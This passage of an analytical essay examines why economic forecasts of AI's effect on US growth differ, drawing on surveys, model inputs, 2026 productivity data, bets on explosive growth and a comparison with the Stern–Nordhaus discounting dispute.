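Agreement on a single input can be just as superficial. AI Frontiers attributes the differences among published forecasts to three disputes: what work AI can do, how fast institutions let firms use it, and whether it can automate innovation. In its account of the first dispute, Acemoglu separates easy tasks, which have clear measures of success and a simple link between action and result, from hard ones such as diagnosing a cough. Anton Korinek thinks difficulty rises gradually, so AI will keep reaching harder tasks as developers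 add compute. Both could estimate that AI affects 20 percent of tasks today and still disagree about whether the share will ever reach 60 percent.

The formula has no separate input for the dispute about innovation. Korinek and colleagues describe the gains from AI improving itself as "hard-coded" into the gain per task. In their extreme scenario, that gain is 0.80 in logarithms at the start of 2030 and is rising by 0.10 a year. A forecaster might choose 0.80 expecting developers to buy more compute, or expecting AI to speed up AI research.

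These reasons lead to the same forecast for 2030 but different ones for later years. If the gain keeps rising by 0.10 a year, it reaches 1.00 in 2032. If self-improvement doubles the yearly rise each year, to 0.20 and then 0.40, it reaches 1.40 instead. With the other inputs at their 2030 values, the product formula gives a TFP gain of 18 percent in the steady case and 25 percent in the accelerating one. Evidence that AI research was slowing down would also matter far more to the forecaster who expected self-improvement.

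### A survey that holds AI progress fixed

Cunningham has argued that forecasters disagree mostly about how fast AI will improve, and much less about economics. Karger and colleagues quote him as writing that "the disagreement is about the AI, not about the economics." If he is right, forecasters who agreed on a measure of AI's abilities should largely agree on growth.

Karger and colleagues tested this in a survey that the Forecasting Research Institute ran between October 2025 and February 2026. Their final sample had 69 economists, 52 AI experts from companies and policy organisations, 38 "superforecasters" with exceptionally accurate records in forecasting tournaments, and 401 members of the public. Answering the questions took eight hours on average, and the experts earned $100 an hour.

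Respondents gave their overall forecasts and then forecasts for three scenarios of what AI could do by 2030:

- In the slow scenario, AI is a capable assistant that can do half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person a day.
- In the moderate scenario, it can do almost all freelance software jobs that take five days, and robots wash dishes as quickly as people.
- In the rapid scenario, it surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks, compresses years of research into months or days, and runs robots that can help in any home or factory.

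An ability counted only if AI matched people's reliability and cost. The scenarios did not specify adoption, so respondents had to judge how fast firms would use these abilities.

| Median forecast of yearly US GDP growth | 2025–2029, overall | 2025–2029, rapid scenario | 2045–2049, overall | 2045–2049, rapid scenario |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% | 3.3% | 2.5% | 3.5% |
| AI experts | 2.5% | 3.7% | 3.0% | 5.3% |
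| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 3.7% | 2.5% | 4.0% |
| General public | 2.4% | 3.5% | 2.8% | 4.5% |

On average, economists gave the rapid scenario a 14 percent chance and the moderate one 47 percent, so they expected substantial progress in AI. Yet even in the rapid scenario, they forecast growth no faster than US growth after the Second World War. Their forecasts imply that the economy in 2050 would be 25 percent larger in the rapid scenario than in their overall forecast. In Korinek and colleagues' extreme scenario, AI performs 30 percent of the economy's tasks and makes GDP 32 percent larger by 2030.

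Economists cited slow adoption most often, and many noted that electricity and computers took decades to raise productivity. Slow adoption explains their 2030 forecast better than their 2050 forecast. In the rapid scenario, the median economist expects generative AI to assist with 24 percent of work hours in 2030 and 62 percent in 2050, but forecast growth is only 0.2 percentage points higher in the later period. Economists must therefore also expect modest savings per task, weak links that strongly limit growth, or gains that mostly arrive before 2045.

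Karger and colleagues split the variance (the squared spread) of economists' forecasts for growth in 2025–2029 by source. About 84 percent came from each economist's own uncertainty, 16.1 percent from disagreement about growth within the same AI scenario, and only 0.3 percent from disagreement about which scenario would happen. If everyone agreed on the scenario, 98 percent of the variance due to disagreement would therefore remain.

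The figure is only 0.3 percent because economists expect AI progress to have little effect on growth. An economist at the upper quartile gave the rapid scenario a 20 percent chance, and one at the lower quartile gave it 6.7 percent. If growth is about 1 point higher in that scenario, this difference in probability changes the overall forecast by only 0.13 points. Economists' growth forecasts for the rapid scenario differ by 1.6 points, from 2.9 percent at the lower quartile to 4.5 percent at the upper quartile.

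The calculation slightly favours this result because it combines the slow and moderate scenarios, so disagreement over which of those will happen counts as disagreement about economics. Economists' median growth forecasts for the two scenarios are only 0.6 percentage points apart, so even their wide disagreement about the slow scenario's probability accounts for roughly 2 percent of the total variance. Counting that 2 percent as disagreement over which scenario will happen would still leave most of the disagreement within scenarios.

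Karger and colleagues point out that respondents may have pictured different AI systems when they read "rapid", which would also make a dispute about AI look like one about economics. The survey displayed historical growth rates prominently, which may have pulled answers towards those rates. Only about 3 percent of the experts they contacted completed the survey. None of these problems seems large enough to reverse a ratio of more than 50 to 1, at least among economists.

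The result doesn't refute Cunningham's claim about published forecasts, because the survey included few people who expect explosive growth. Acemoglu and GATE assume AI with very different abilities, while most surveyed economists expect modest growth whatever AI can do. Still, an economist who forecasts 3.3 percent growth with AI that surpasses people at most tasks differs from GATE on much more than AI's abilities. Later evidence suggests the same, since members of a separate expert panel in February 2026 thought rapid progress more likely than Karger and colleagues' respondents had, but made similar economic forecasts.

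### What the public disagrees about

In August 2026, Korinek and colleagues surveyed 10,980 US adults. They asked about the inputs to their model, then used the model to calculate the growth that each person's answers implied. For the affected share, they listed eight tasks, from routine emails to a Nobel-level discovery, and asked when AI would do each as well as a skilled professional. They also asked how often people would use AI for tasks it could do and how much time it saved.

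The table shows the quartiles of the answers. The last column estimates how much each input contributes to the spread of the product.

| Input | Lower quartile | Median | Upper quartile | Upper quartile divided by lower | Share of the spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Affected share | 0.20 | 0.44 | 0.59 | 3.0 | 14% |
| Diffusion share | 0.22 | 0.40 | 0.61 | 2.8 | 13% |
| Gain per task, in logarithms | 0.09 | 0.44 | 1.02 | 11.3 | 73% |

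The estimate assumes the inputs are independent and lognormal, meaning their logarithms follow a bell curve. The variance of each input's logarithm is then proportional to the squared log of its quartile ratio. These squares are 1.17, 1.04 and 5.89, and the last makes up 73 percent of the total. So most of the public's disagreement about the product appears to be about how much AI helps with a task, whereas Acemoglu disagrees with Aghion and Bunel mainly about how many tasks it affects.

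But about 30 percent of respondents said that AI saves no time, and a lognormal distribution can't include a gain of zero. Since that is more than a quarter of them, the lower quartile should be zero. Korinek and colleagues report 0.09 because they spread the people who chose each answer evenly over a range of values around it. The 73 percent is sensitive to this smoothing. A lower quartile of 0.05 would raise the gain's share to 80 percent, and one of 0.22, the value for "a little less time", would reduce it to 52 percent.

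A calculation without logarithms avoids this problem. With the other inputs at their medians, moving the gain per task from its lower to its upper quartile changes the TFP gain by 9.8 percentage points. Doing the same with the affected share changes it by 4.1 points, and with the diffusion share by 4.5. If each input's contribution to the spread is measured by the square of its change, the gain per task accounts for 72 percent of the total, or 76 percent if its lower quartile is zero. The estimate of about 70 percent therefore holds up, as long as the inputs are roughly independent.

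The answers may not measure the right thing. Time savings account for most of the spread, but the survey measured them less directly than any other input. The question was about a task that today's AI is well suited for, and Korinek and colleagues used the answers as values for 2030. Someone who thinks AI saves no time now but will be very useful in 2030 would count as expecting no gain. People who hadn't used AI at work answered for a worker they had seen or heard of.

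Answers about the affected share also depended on the question's wording. Based on the eight tasks, the median worker in a cognitive occupation expects AI to be able to do 71 percent of knowledge work by 2030. When workers were asked about their own working hours, the median answer was 27 percent. The first figure is 2.6 times the second, a ratio nearly as large as the one between Aghion and Bunel's affected share and Acemoglu's.

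The model also adds assumptions that respondents may not share. If someone expects no time savings but otherwise gives the median answers, the TFP gain is zero, but by the model's simplified equations GDP still rises by about 5 percent before any increase in unemployment. This is because the model assumes that AI takes over some tasks even though it does them no more cheaply. Machines then need about 12 percent more capital, which raises output.

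A real firm would have no reason to pay for those machines. In the example, the cost of using capital rises by 4 percent and wages fall by almost 3 percent, so workers would be cheaper. Korinek and colleagues mention that firms would give a task back to workers if capital became too expensive relative to wages, but when the gain is zero, any rise in the relative cost of capital is enough to make them do so. This may be why the lower quartile of the model's GDP results is as high as 3 percent, even though so many respondents expect AI to save no time.

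The median respondent's GDP result is 8.6 percent above the no-AI path at the start of 2030, or average growth of about 3.7 percent a year from 2025 to 2029. When Karger and colleagues asked the public directly for a growth forecast, the median was 2.4 percent. The surveys had different samples and took place months apart, so some of the gap may reflect changing opinions. But the gap is too large to treat the model's result as the public's own forecast. People can accept all of the model's inputs and still reject the growth rate it calculates from them.

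### A similar dispute in climate economics

Climate economists had a comparable argument about the discount rate, which converts future costs into today's money. It matters because people pay to cut emissions now, while most of the benefits come decades later. The usual formula is

discount rate = δ + η × g

Here δ is how much less someone's welfare counts for each year it is delayed, g is the growth rate of consumption per person, and η measures how quickly an extra dollar loses value as people get richer.

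In a 2006 review for the British government, *The Economics of Climate Change*, Nicholas Stern set δ at 0.1 percent, η at 1 and growth at about 1.3 percent, for a discount rate of 1.4 percent. William Nordhaus, who created the climate model DICE, preferred a δ of 1.5 percent and an η of 2, which gives a rate of 5.5 percent if growth is 2 percent. Preventing $1,000 of climate damage a hundred years from now is worth $249 today at Stern's rate and $5 at Nordhaus's.

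Reducing the dispute to this number clarified it. In *A Review of the Stern Review on the Economics of Climate Change* (2007), Nordhaus ran DICE with Stern's values for δ and η, and the recommended carbon price for 2015 rose from about $35 a ton of carbon to about $360. Readers could see that two economists who broadly accepted the same climate science recommended very different policies mainly because they valued the future differently. Readers could also see that Stern gave later generations almost equal weight on ethical grounds, while Nordhaus wanted a rate consistent with market returns.

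But the rate combined several claims, and different combinations could give the same result. When Nordhaus kept Stern's near-zero δ and raised η to match market returns, the carbon price fell back to about $36. So someone could share Stern's view of future generations and still agree with Nordhaus on policy, if they thought an extra dollar would matter much less to richer descendants.

The focus on discounting also drew attention away from weaker parts of the models. Martin Weitzman argued in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2009) that a small chance of disaster could matter more than the discount rate. Robert Pindyck went further in *Climate Change Policy* (2013) and called the models "close to useless" for policy analysis. He objected to arbitrary discount rates and to climate damage equations that had no basis in theory or data. Agreeing on a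 discount rate would not have fixed the damage equations or the treatment of catastrophes.

Forecasters of AI's effect on growth have an advantage over the climate economists because researchers can measure how often firms use AI and how much time it saves, while no measurement can settle how much future generations should count. But the forecasters don't agree on the rest of the model. Stern and Nordhaus both used the discounting formula, whereas a growth forecaster who accepts another forecaster's estimate of the affected share may still reject the assumptions about weak links, investment and displaced workers.

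### Fixing the parameter

Nordhaus's experiment with Stern's values works as a general test. We can measure how much of a disagreement a parameter explains by giving both forecasters the same value and seeing how much of the gap remains.

The forecasts must first refer to the same quantity, place and period. Each forecaster then reruns their own model with the other's value of the parameter, so that the two models can be compared at both values. Both comparisons are necessary because some assumptions, such as the elasticity of substitution, matter only when AI's savings are large. Two forecasters who compared their models only at the low value could wrongly conclude that they agreed about how the economy works.

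The test gives very different results for the disputes so far.

| Forecasts | Parameter held equal | Gap before | Gap after | Share remaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu, Aghion and Bunel | Affected share | 10.3-fold | 3.4-fold | 53% |
| Acemoglu, Aghion and Bunel | All three AI inputs | 10.3-fold | 1.07-fold | 3% |
| GATE, Jones and Tonetti (growth of total labour) | Pace of automation | 14-fold | 1.8- to 1.9-fold | 21 to 24% |
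| Economists in Karger and colleagues' survey | AI scenario | – | – | 98% |

The survey's shares are measured in variance and the others in logarithms, so small differences between the rows mean little. The large differences show that a single parameter explains most of the disagreement between two models that treat the economy similarly, such as GATE and the model of Jones and Tonetti, but almost none of the disagreement among the surveyed economists.

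The test can also compare a survey with a model. In Karger and colleagues' survey, the median economist's overall forecast is that generative AI will assist with 10.1 percent of work hours in 2030. In Korinek and colleagues' substantial scenario, AI performs 12 percent of the economy's tasks. The measures differ, but they suggest similar amounts of AI use. The growth forecasts are further apart, with the economists expecting 2.5 percent a year from 2025 to 2029 and the substantial scenario averaging about 3.6 percent.

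If the GDP gain shrinks in proportion to AI use, lowering AI use in the scenario to 10.1 percent would reduce its growth to about 3.4 percent. That would leave 0.9 points of the original 1.1-point gap, so the difference in AI use explains less than a fifth of the gap.

Most of the rest doesn't seem to come from productivity either. Economists expect TFP growth of 1.2 percent a year, compared with about 1.5 percent in the adjusted scenario. That difference leaves about 0.6 points of the GDP gap, which must come from growth in capital and labour. The medians come from separate questions, so this comparison is rough, but it suggests that these economists and Korinek and colleagues should argue less about AI use and more about how much firms will invest and how many people will work.

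## Checking forecasts against the data

Researchers can check the forecasts against data on output and productivity, and the assumptions behind them against data on how people use AI. By late 2026, US statistics showed a large investment boom but little clear effect of AI on productivity.

### Output and productivity in late 2026

US GDP grew at an annual rate of 4.3 percent in the third quarter of 2026, according to *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter* (Brown, 2026). Growth had been 0.2 percent in the last quarter of 2025 and a little over 2 percent in the first two quarters of 2026, so GDP rose only about 2.2 percent over the four quarters. The Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) reports in *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent* (November 2026) that output per hour rose 2.1 percent from a year earlier, which is near the low end of its range over the past two years.

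Much of the third-quarter growth came from building AI infrastructure. Rainey (2026) reports in *US Economic Growth Jumps on Massive AI Investment* that, in the first official estimate, business investment grew at an annual rate of 12.7 percent and investment in computers at 37.4 percent. Housing investment fell, and chip imports offset part of the gain.

Building data centres raises GDP only while the boom lasts, whereas the gains from using AI appear when a bank or hospital, for example, produces more per hour because its staff have AI. *The AI Buildout and the Economy* (Soto, Thieu and Allen, 2026), a Federal Reserve note, finds that the evidence up to July fits a "buildout phase", in which AI's effects are still concentrated in parts of the economy.

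Productivity has nonetheless grown faster in recent years than in the 2010s, and economists disagree about how much AI has contributed. In the Federal Reserve staff paper published in November, Carollo and colleagues find that AI's effect on aggregate productivity appears small so far. They think the pickup mostly reflects factors that predate the spread of generative AI, but they still expect AI to have large and lasting effects on productivity. They did most of their analysis in June 2026.

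Economists disagree about whether AI's effect already appears in the data. Fortune (2026) reported that in February 2026 the economist Erik Brynjolfsson pointed to a revision that cut US job growth in 2025 from 584,000 to 181,000 as a sign of AI's effect. If fewer people produced the same output, each produced more. Torsten Slok, chief economist of the investment firm Apollo, saw no sign of AI in the data. Imas changed his assessment in March, writing in *What is the impact of AI on productivity?* that the revised data did show signs of gains from AI.

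The revision is evidence of higher productivity, but not of any particular cause. AI would be a more convincing explanation if the industries that use it most accounted for most of the improvement. Çakır Melek and Miller (2026) found in *A New U.S. Productivity Chapter?* that industries with higher AI adoption had faster productivity growth, but adoption explained little of the overall shift, and a few industries accounted for most of the gains. The Kansas City Fed's chart of their data shows a clear climb from the third quarter of 2022, just before the release of ChatGPT, but part of that climb is a recovery from a fall earlier that year.

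The St. Louis Fed's *Early signs of AI-driven productivity growth in the information sector* (2026) finds that productivity in that sector has grown much faster than usual since generative AI appeared. This is suggestive, but the sector includes companies that make software as well as those that use it. In *Is Software Eating the World?* (2026), Bontadini, Corrado and colleagues cite their own estimate that software-producing industries, about 6 percent of the nonfarm economy, contributed more than 40 percent of the acceleration in TFP after 2017. That acceleration began five years before ChatGPT, which supports the staff paper's explanation.

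Data revisions alone are larger than the AI effect in dispute. In March 2026, revised and new data raised BLS's figure for average productivity growth since the end of 2019 from 2.0 to 2.2 percent a year. Over six years, the difference adds up to about 1 percent of output per hour. In Korinek and colleagues' "substantial" scenario, AI had raised TFP by only about 0.3 percent by mid-2026.

### How long it takes to detect an effect in GDP

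Current GDP can't show which of the three scenarios is closest to reality. Korinek and colleagues put them within a few tenths of a percent of GDP before mid-2026, and almost all of the divergence comes after 2027. The small effects seen so far are consistent with both the early stages of the extreme scenario and a future in which AI never matters much to the economy.

Once the scenarios diverge, ordinary fluctuations still hide small effects. From 2000 to 2024, annual US growth had a standard deviation of about 1.8 percentage points, so 2 points is a reasonable round figure. If the years are independent, average growth over n years has a standard error of 2/√n. An increase of Δ points equals two standard errors, a common threshold for detection, when

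n = (2 × 2 / Δ)²

By 2030, AI adds 0.4 percentage points to yearly growth in the modest scenario, 3.4 in the substantial one and 13.4 in the extreme one. The table is based on the assumption that growth stays that much higher after 2030.

| Extra growth per year | Years until it equals two standard errors | Years for an 80% chance of detecting it |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 points | 100 | 200 |
| 1 point | 16 | 32 |
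| 3.4 points | 1.4 | 2.8 |
| 13.4 points | under 1 | under 1 |

The last column is longer because an effect of exactly two standard errors has only an even chance of passing the test. Half the time, the measured average falls below the true average by chance.

These times also assume that the forecaster knows how fast the economy would have grown without AI. If that rate is estimated from 25 years of past data, its standard error is 0.4 points. The forecaster could then never detect the modest effect, even with unlimited future data, because the uncertainty about that rate is as large as the effect. The time needed to detect the substantial effect hardly changes.

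Strong growth for a few years can also have a temporary cause. The US economy grew more than 4 percent a year on average from 1996 to 2000 and then slowed. According to Korinek and colleagues, growth in that boom peaked at 4.7 percent in 1999, so a year at the substantial scenario's 5.4 percent would stand out only a little. Single quarters are even less informative. The government's estimate of growth in the third quarter of 2026 rose from 3.4 to 4.3 percent in four weeks, a revision more than twice as large as the modest effect.

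Some statistical models need less data because they allow for fewer possibilities. The San Francisco Fed's *Have We Entered an Era of High Productivity Growth?* uses one that treats productivity growth as switching between a high and a low regime and calculates the probability of being in each. This model could detect a return to the growth of the late 1990s fairly soon. It is less suited to testing forecasts of explosive growth, because its high regime is estimated from past data.

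### What changes sooner

A forecaster can check a model's inputs before its output. The next table gives values for the start of 2028, calculated from the same curves as the scenarios' 2030 values. The GDP row is approximate because it assumes that GDP rises in proportion to the TFP gain, as it does by 2030.

| | Mid-2026 | Modest, 2028 | Substantial, 2028 | Extreme, 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Affected share | 14% | 16% | 20% | 29% |
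| Diffusion share | 10% | 14% | 19% | 25% |
| Share of all work done with AI | 1.4% | 2.2% | 3.9% | 7.5% |
| Fall in cost per task | 26–36% | 26% | 32% | 45% |
| AI use delegated outright | 50–75% | 50% | 75% | 90% |
| GDP growth during 2027 | – | 2.2% | 3.2% | 6.2% |

The share of work done with AI grows more than fivefold in 18 months in the extreme scenario and by about 60 percent in the modest one. Good data on AI use could therefore be enough to distinguish these two scenarios by early 2028. But a one-percentage-point difference in GDP growth between the modest and substantial scenarios would be well within normal variation.

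Adoption is the easiest of these to track. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the U.S. Economy* (Allen, 2026) reports that about 18 percent of US firms used AI at the end of 2025, and Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (December 2026) gives the latest Census Bureau figure as a quarter. But a firm counts as an adopter whether it uses AI for one email or for most of its work. In *AI, Productivity, and Work*, Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026) surveyed executives and found adoption widespread but shallow. Estimating the diffusion share would require survey data on how often workers use AI for particular tasks. The current value of 10 percent for that share is a judgement, and an error of five percentage points would be as large as the gap between the modest and substantial scenarios in 2028.

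Field trials measure the gain per task. Because they can compare similar workers with and without AI, they provide the best evidence of cause and effect on this list. But a faster task need not mean more output. If programmers write code in half the time but reviewers take as long as before, the company may release no more software. Baslandze and colleagues also find that measured gains lag behind those executives perceive, and that they come mainly from innovation and higher demand rather than lower costs. A trial that records only time saved would miss some of those benefits.

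Each scenario holds constant the share of work that people delegate outright, so the scenarios differ in this share from the start. Korinek and colleagues cite Anthropic data in which about half of the use of its chat product looks like automation, as does about three quarters of the use through its API, which lets other software call its models. These figures describe one company's customers, and they can rise because customers move from chat to automated software, even if nobody changes how they do a given task. Delegating a request also isn't the same as automating the task, because a person may spend an hour checking the answer.

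The price of AI services could give an earlier signal, because falling prices encourage firms to use AI for more work. Bontadini and colleagues adjust the price for what a model can do. If a subscription still costs $20 a month but the model can do twice as much, the price of a unit of AI work has halved, but an index that tracks only the subscription price would show no change. Prices per token, the small units of text by which companies bill for AI, also may not show such a fall. Soto and colleagues note that a better model may cost more per token but need fewer tokens for a task.

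Taken alone, a trial version of the adjusted index suggests that AI will spread widely in the coming years, but Bontadini and colleagues' estimates of how firms switch between inputs give a less optimistic picture, consistent with weak links and too little investment in reorganising work. A price index is therefore more useful for forecasting adoption than for forecasting GDP, since AI could become very cheap for tasks that were never limiting output.

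Capital's share of income is the slowest of these indicators, but it reflects the whole economy. By 2030, the labour share falls from 60 percent to 59.4 percent in the modest scenario, 56.1 in the substantial one and 45.2 in the extreme one. The fall in the substantial scenario is almost as large as the decline over the four decades after 1980, so it would be easy to detect.

The share of income that goes to AI capital in particular is harder to interpret. In the simplest version of Bontadini and colleagues' model, with only AI capital and labour,

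AI capital's income / labour's income = constant × (wage / price of using AI capital)^(σ−1)

Here σ is the elasticity of substitution between AI capital and labour. Suppose the price of using AI halves relative to wages. AI capital's income then rises 41 percent relative to labour's if σ = 1.5, but falls 29 percent if σ = 0.5. A low share of income going to AI capital could therefore mean either that firms use little AI or that they use a great deal of very cheap AI. Official statistics also obscure which industries use AI capital. When a hospital rents AI through the cloud, the statistics record the payment as an ordinary purchase by the hospital and the profit as income of the software industry.

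Comparing productivity across industries avoids some of these problems, because a recession or an oil shock affects many industries at once, so its effect partly cancels out. Soto and colleagues divide industries by exposure to AI. Productivity has grown faster in the most exposed group, which includes finance and professional services, but this was also true before generative AI, and the trends have been fairly stable. A widening gap in growth rates would be better evidence of AI's effect than a year of strong GDP growth, especially if it appeared outside the companies that produce AI.

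### Nordhaus's tests for acceleration

In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, Nordhaus (2021) used indicators of this kind to ask whether computing was about to cause explosive growth. In his model, growth accelerates without limit if information can readily replace other inputs. In that case, as computing gets cheaper, firms and households spend a growing share of their money on it, capital's share of income rises, and productivity growth speeds up. If information can't easily replace other inputs, computing's share of spending shrinks as it gets cheaper, and growth stays moderate.

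Most of his seven tests were negative, including the one for accelerating productivity. The exceptions were capital's share of income and information technology's share of the capital stock, which were both rising. Extending those two trends put the acceleration roughly a century or more away.

Later data on the same questions are mixed. Productivity growth has picked up, though the Federal Reserve staff paper attributes most of the increase to causes that predate generative AI. Jones and Tonetti find that the share of US business income going to computers has fallen since 2000, which is evidence against acceleration. However, the rising income shares that Bontadini and colleagues report for software-related assets suggest acceleration.

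The tests are better at showing whether the conditions for explosive growth are present than at predicting when it will begin. Nordhaus's estimate of a century comes from extending slow trends in data that end before generative AI. If capital's share rose by 15 percentage points in less than four years, as it does in the extreme scenario, the same extrapolation would move the date from the next century to the next decade or so.

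### What bets can reveal

Moll has bet that US GDP per person, as measured by official data, will not grow 15 percent in any single year through 2033. The terms in *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* exclude AI systems from the population count, even if official statistics one day include them. Moll staked $40,000 against $10,000 from the philosopher William MacAskill, and Andrew Ho took the larger bets against Samuel Albanie and Tom Cohen at the same four-to-one odds.

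A win for Moll would be weak evidence for his own baseline of 4 to 5 percent. He would still win if income per person grew 14 percent every year from 2027 to 2033, ending up two and a half times as high.

The bet's outcome also depends on both AI's abilities and everything else that affects growth. Korinek and colleagues report growth in logarithms, so the extreme scenario's 15.4 percent is 16.6 percent in ordinary terms, or about 16 percent per person. MacAskill's side would then narrowly win the bet in early 2030. But if capital is harder to expand, with a supply elasticity of 1 instead of 3, GDP ends up 21 percent above the no-AI path rather than 32 percent. If growth shrinks in proportion, it reaches only about 12 percent and Moll wins, even though AI's abilities are the same.

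How much either result should change someone's mind depends on what they expected. Suppose a person gives equal odds to two theories, one implying a 40 percent chance of a year of 15 percent growth by the end of 2033 and the other a 1 percent chance. Together they imply a 20.5 percent chance, close to the bet's break-even point. The person's confidence in the first theory should fall from 50 to 38 percent if no such year occurs and rise to 98 percent if one does.

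An older pair of bets sets a higher threshold over a longer period. In *Explosive Growth Bet*, Caplan (2023) bets Matthew Barnett that world output will not exceed its previous yearly peak by 30 percent in any year before 2043. Barnett made a similar bet with Ted Sanders, which he wins if either world output or world energy consumption grows by 30 percent. The energy condition is useful because statisticians could underestimate the output of an economy full of new AI services but would be less likely to miss a surge in energy use.

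Caplan argues that building permits, scarce resources and politics will slow AI down. Barnett expects AI workers to multiply much faster than human ones. Barnett's bet with Caplan and MacAskill's bet with Moll both pay four to one, so Barnett and MacAskill each break even if their chance of winning is 20 percent.

These odds are an imperfect measure of belief, and they come from a few people's wagers rather than a market. Someone who expects rapid growth might demand better odds than their true probability implies, because money may be worth less to the winner after explosive growth. Barnett and his opponents partly addressed this by staking shares in a US stock index fund instead of fixed sums, since Caplan thinks $2,000 would be trivial in 2043 if Barnett were right. The Moll bet adjusts its stakes only for inflation.

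### Back-testing on the computer boom

Forecasters can test both methods before 2033 by applying them to an earlier technology, such as computers. In 1987, the economist Robert Solow wrote, "You can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics," a line that Fortune (2026) applies to AI. The gains from computers appeared years later, so the 1990s are a good test.

The first step is to choose a date, such as the end of 1995, and use only what forecasters knew then. This means using the data as they stood on that date, because later revisions contain information that forecasters didn't have. The St. Louis Fed keeps old versions of many series for this purpose.

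Aghion and Bunel's figures allow a rough test of trend extrapolation. Productivity grew 1.4 percent a year before 1995 and 2.2 percent a year over the next ten years, so extending the old trend would have put output per hour about 8 percent too low by the end of the decade. Aghion and Bunel's own method, which adds electricity's 1.3 points to the old trend, would have been somewhat closer. It gives a forecast of 2.7 percent a year, half a point too high.

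Productivity growth slowed again around 2005, so extrapolating from the boom would have failed too. A test that ended before the slowdown would favour optimistic extrapolation. *Kurzweilomics Revisited*, an essay from the Foundation for American Innovation, examines a 2001 forecast by the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who extrapolates trends in computing. According to the essay, his argument implied US growth of at least 3.5 percent a year from about 2002. Actual growth through 2024 averaged about 2.2 percent, which left the economy a quarter smaller than it would have been at 3.5 percent.

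Checking a growth model against the data takes two runs. The first uses the inputs that people expected in 1995, such as how fast firms would buy computers and how fast prices would fall. The second uses the actual values of those inputs. The difference between the runs shows how much of the error came from the inputs. Any error left in the second run comes from the equations or from events outside the model.

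Suppose income from computers makes up 4 percent of national income, and a forecaster expects the amount of computing equipment to grow 15 percent a year. Multiplying the two gives a forecast contribution to economic growth of 0.6 percentage points. If the equipment actually grows 30 percent a year, the contribution is 1.2 points, twice the forecast, even though the equation was correct.

In *Computers and Output Growth Revisited* (1994), Stephen Oliner and Daniel Sichel found that computers had contributed little to growth because they were a small part of the capital stock. In *The Resurgence of Growth in the Late 1990s* (2000), they applied the same framework to newer data and attributed about two thirds of a one-point rise in productivity growth to using information technology and producing computers. The framework could explain the boom once the data were available, but to predict it,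 a forecaster in 1994 would have needed to foresee the surge in investment and the progress in making computers. Forecasters today face the same difficulty with AI's diffusion share and gain per task.

The test should also cover other starting dates, such as 1985, 1990, 2000 and 2005. It should compare each method's errors with those of a forecast that growth will stay the same. Otherwise a method could score well just because it predicts faster growth and the tester chose a boom period. The forecaster should set the rules for choosing data and inputs before looking at the results, and include technologies that disappointed as well as those that raised growth.
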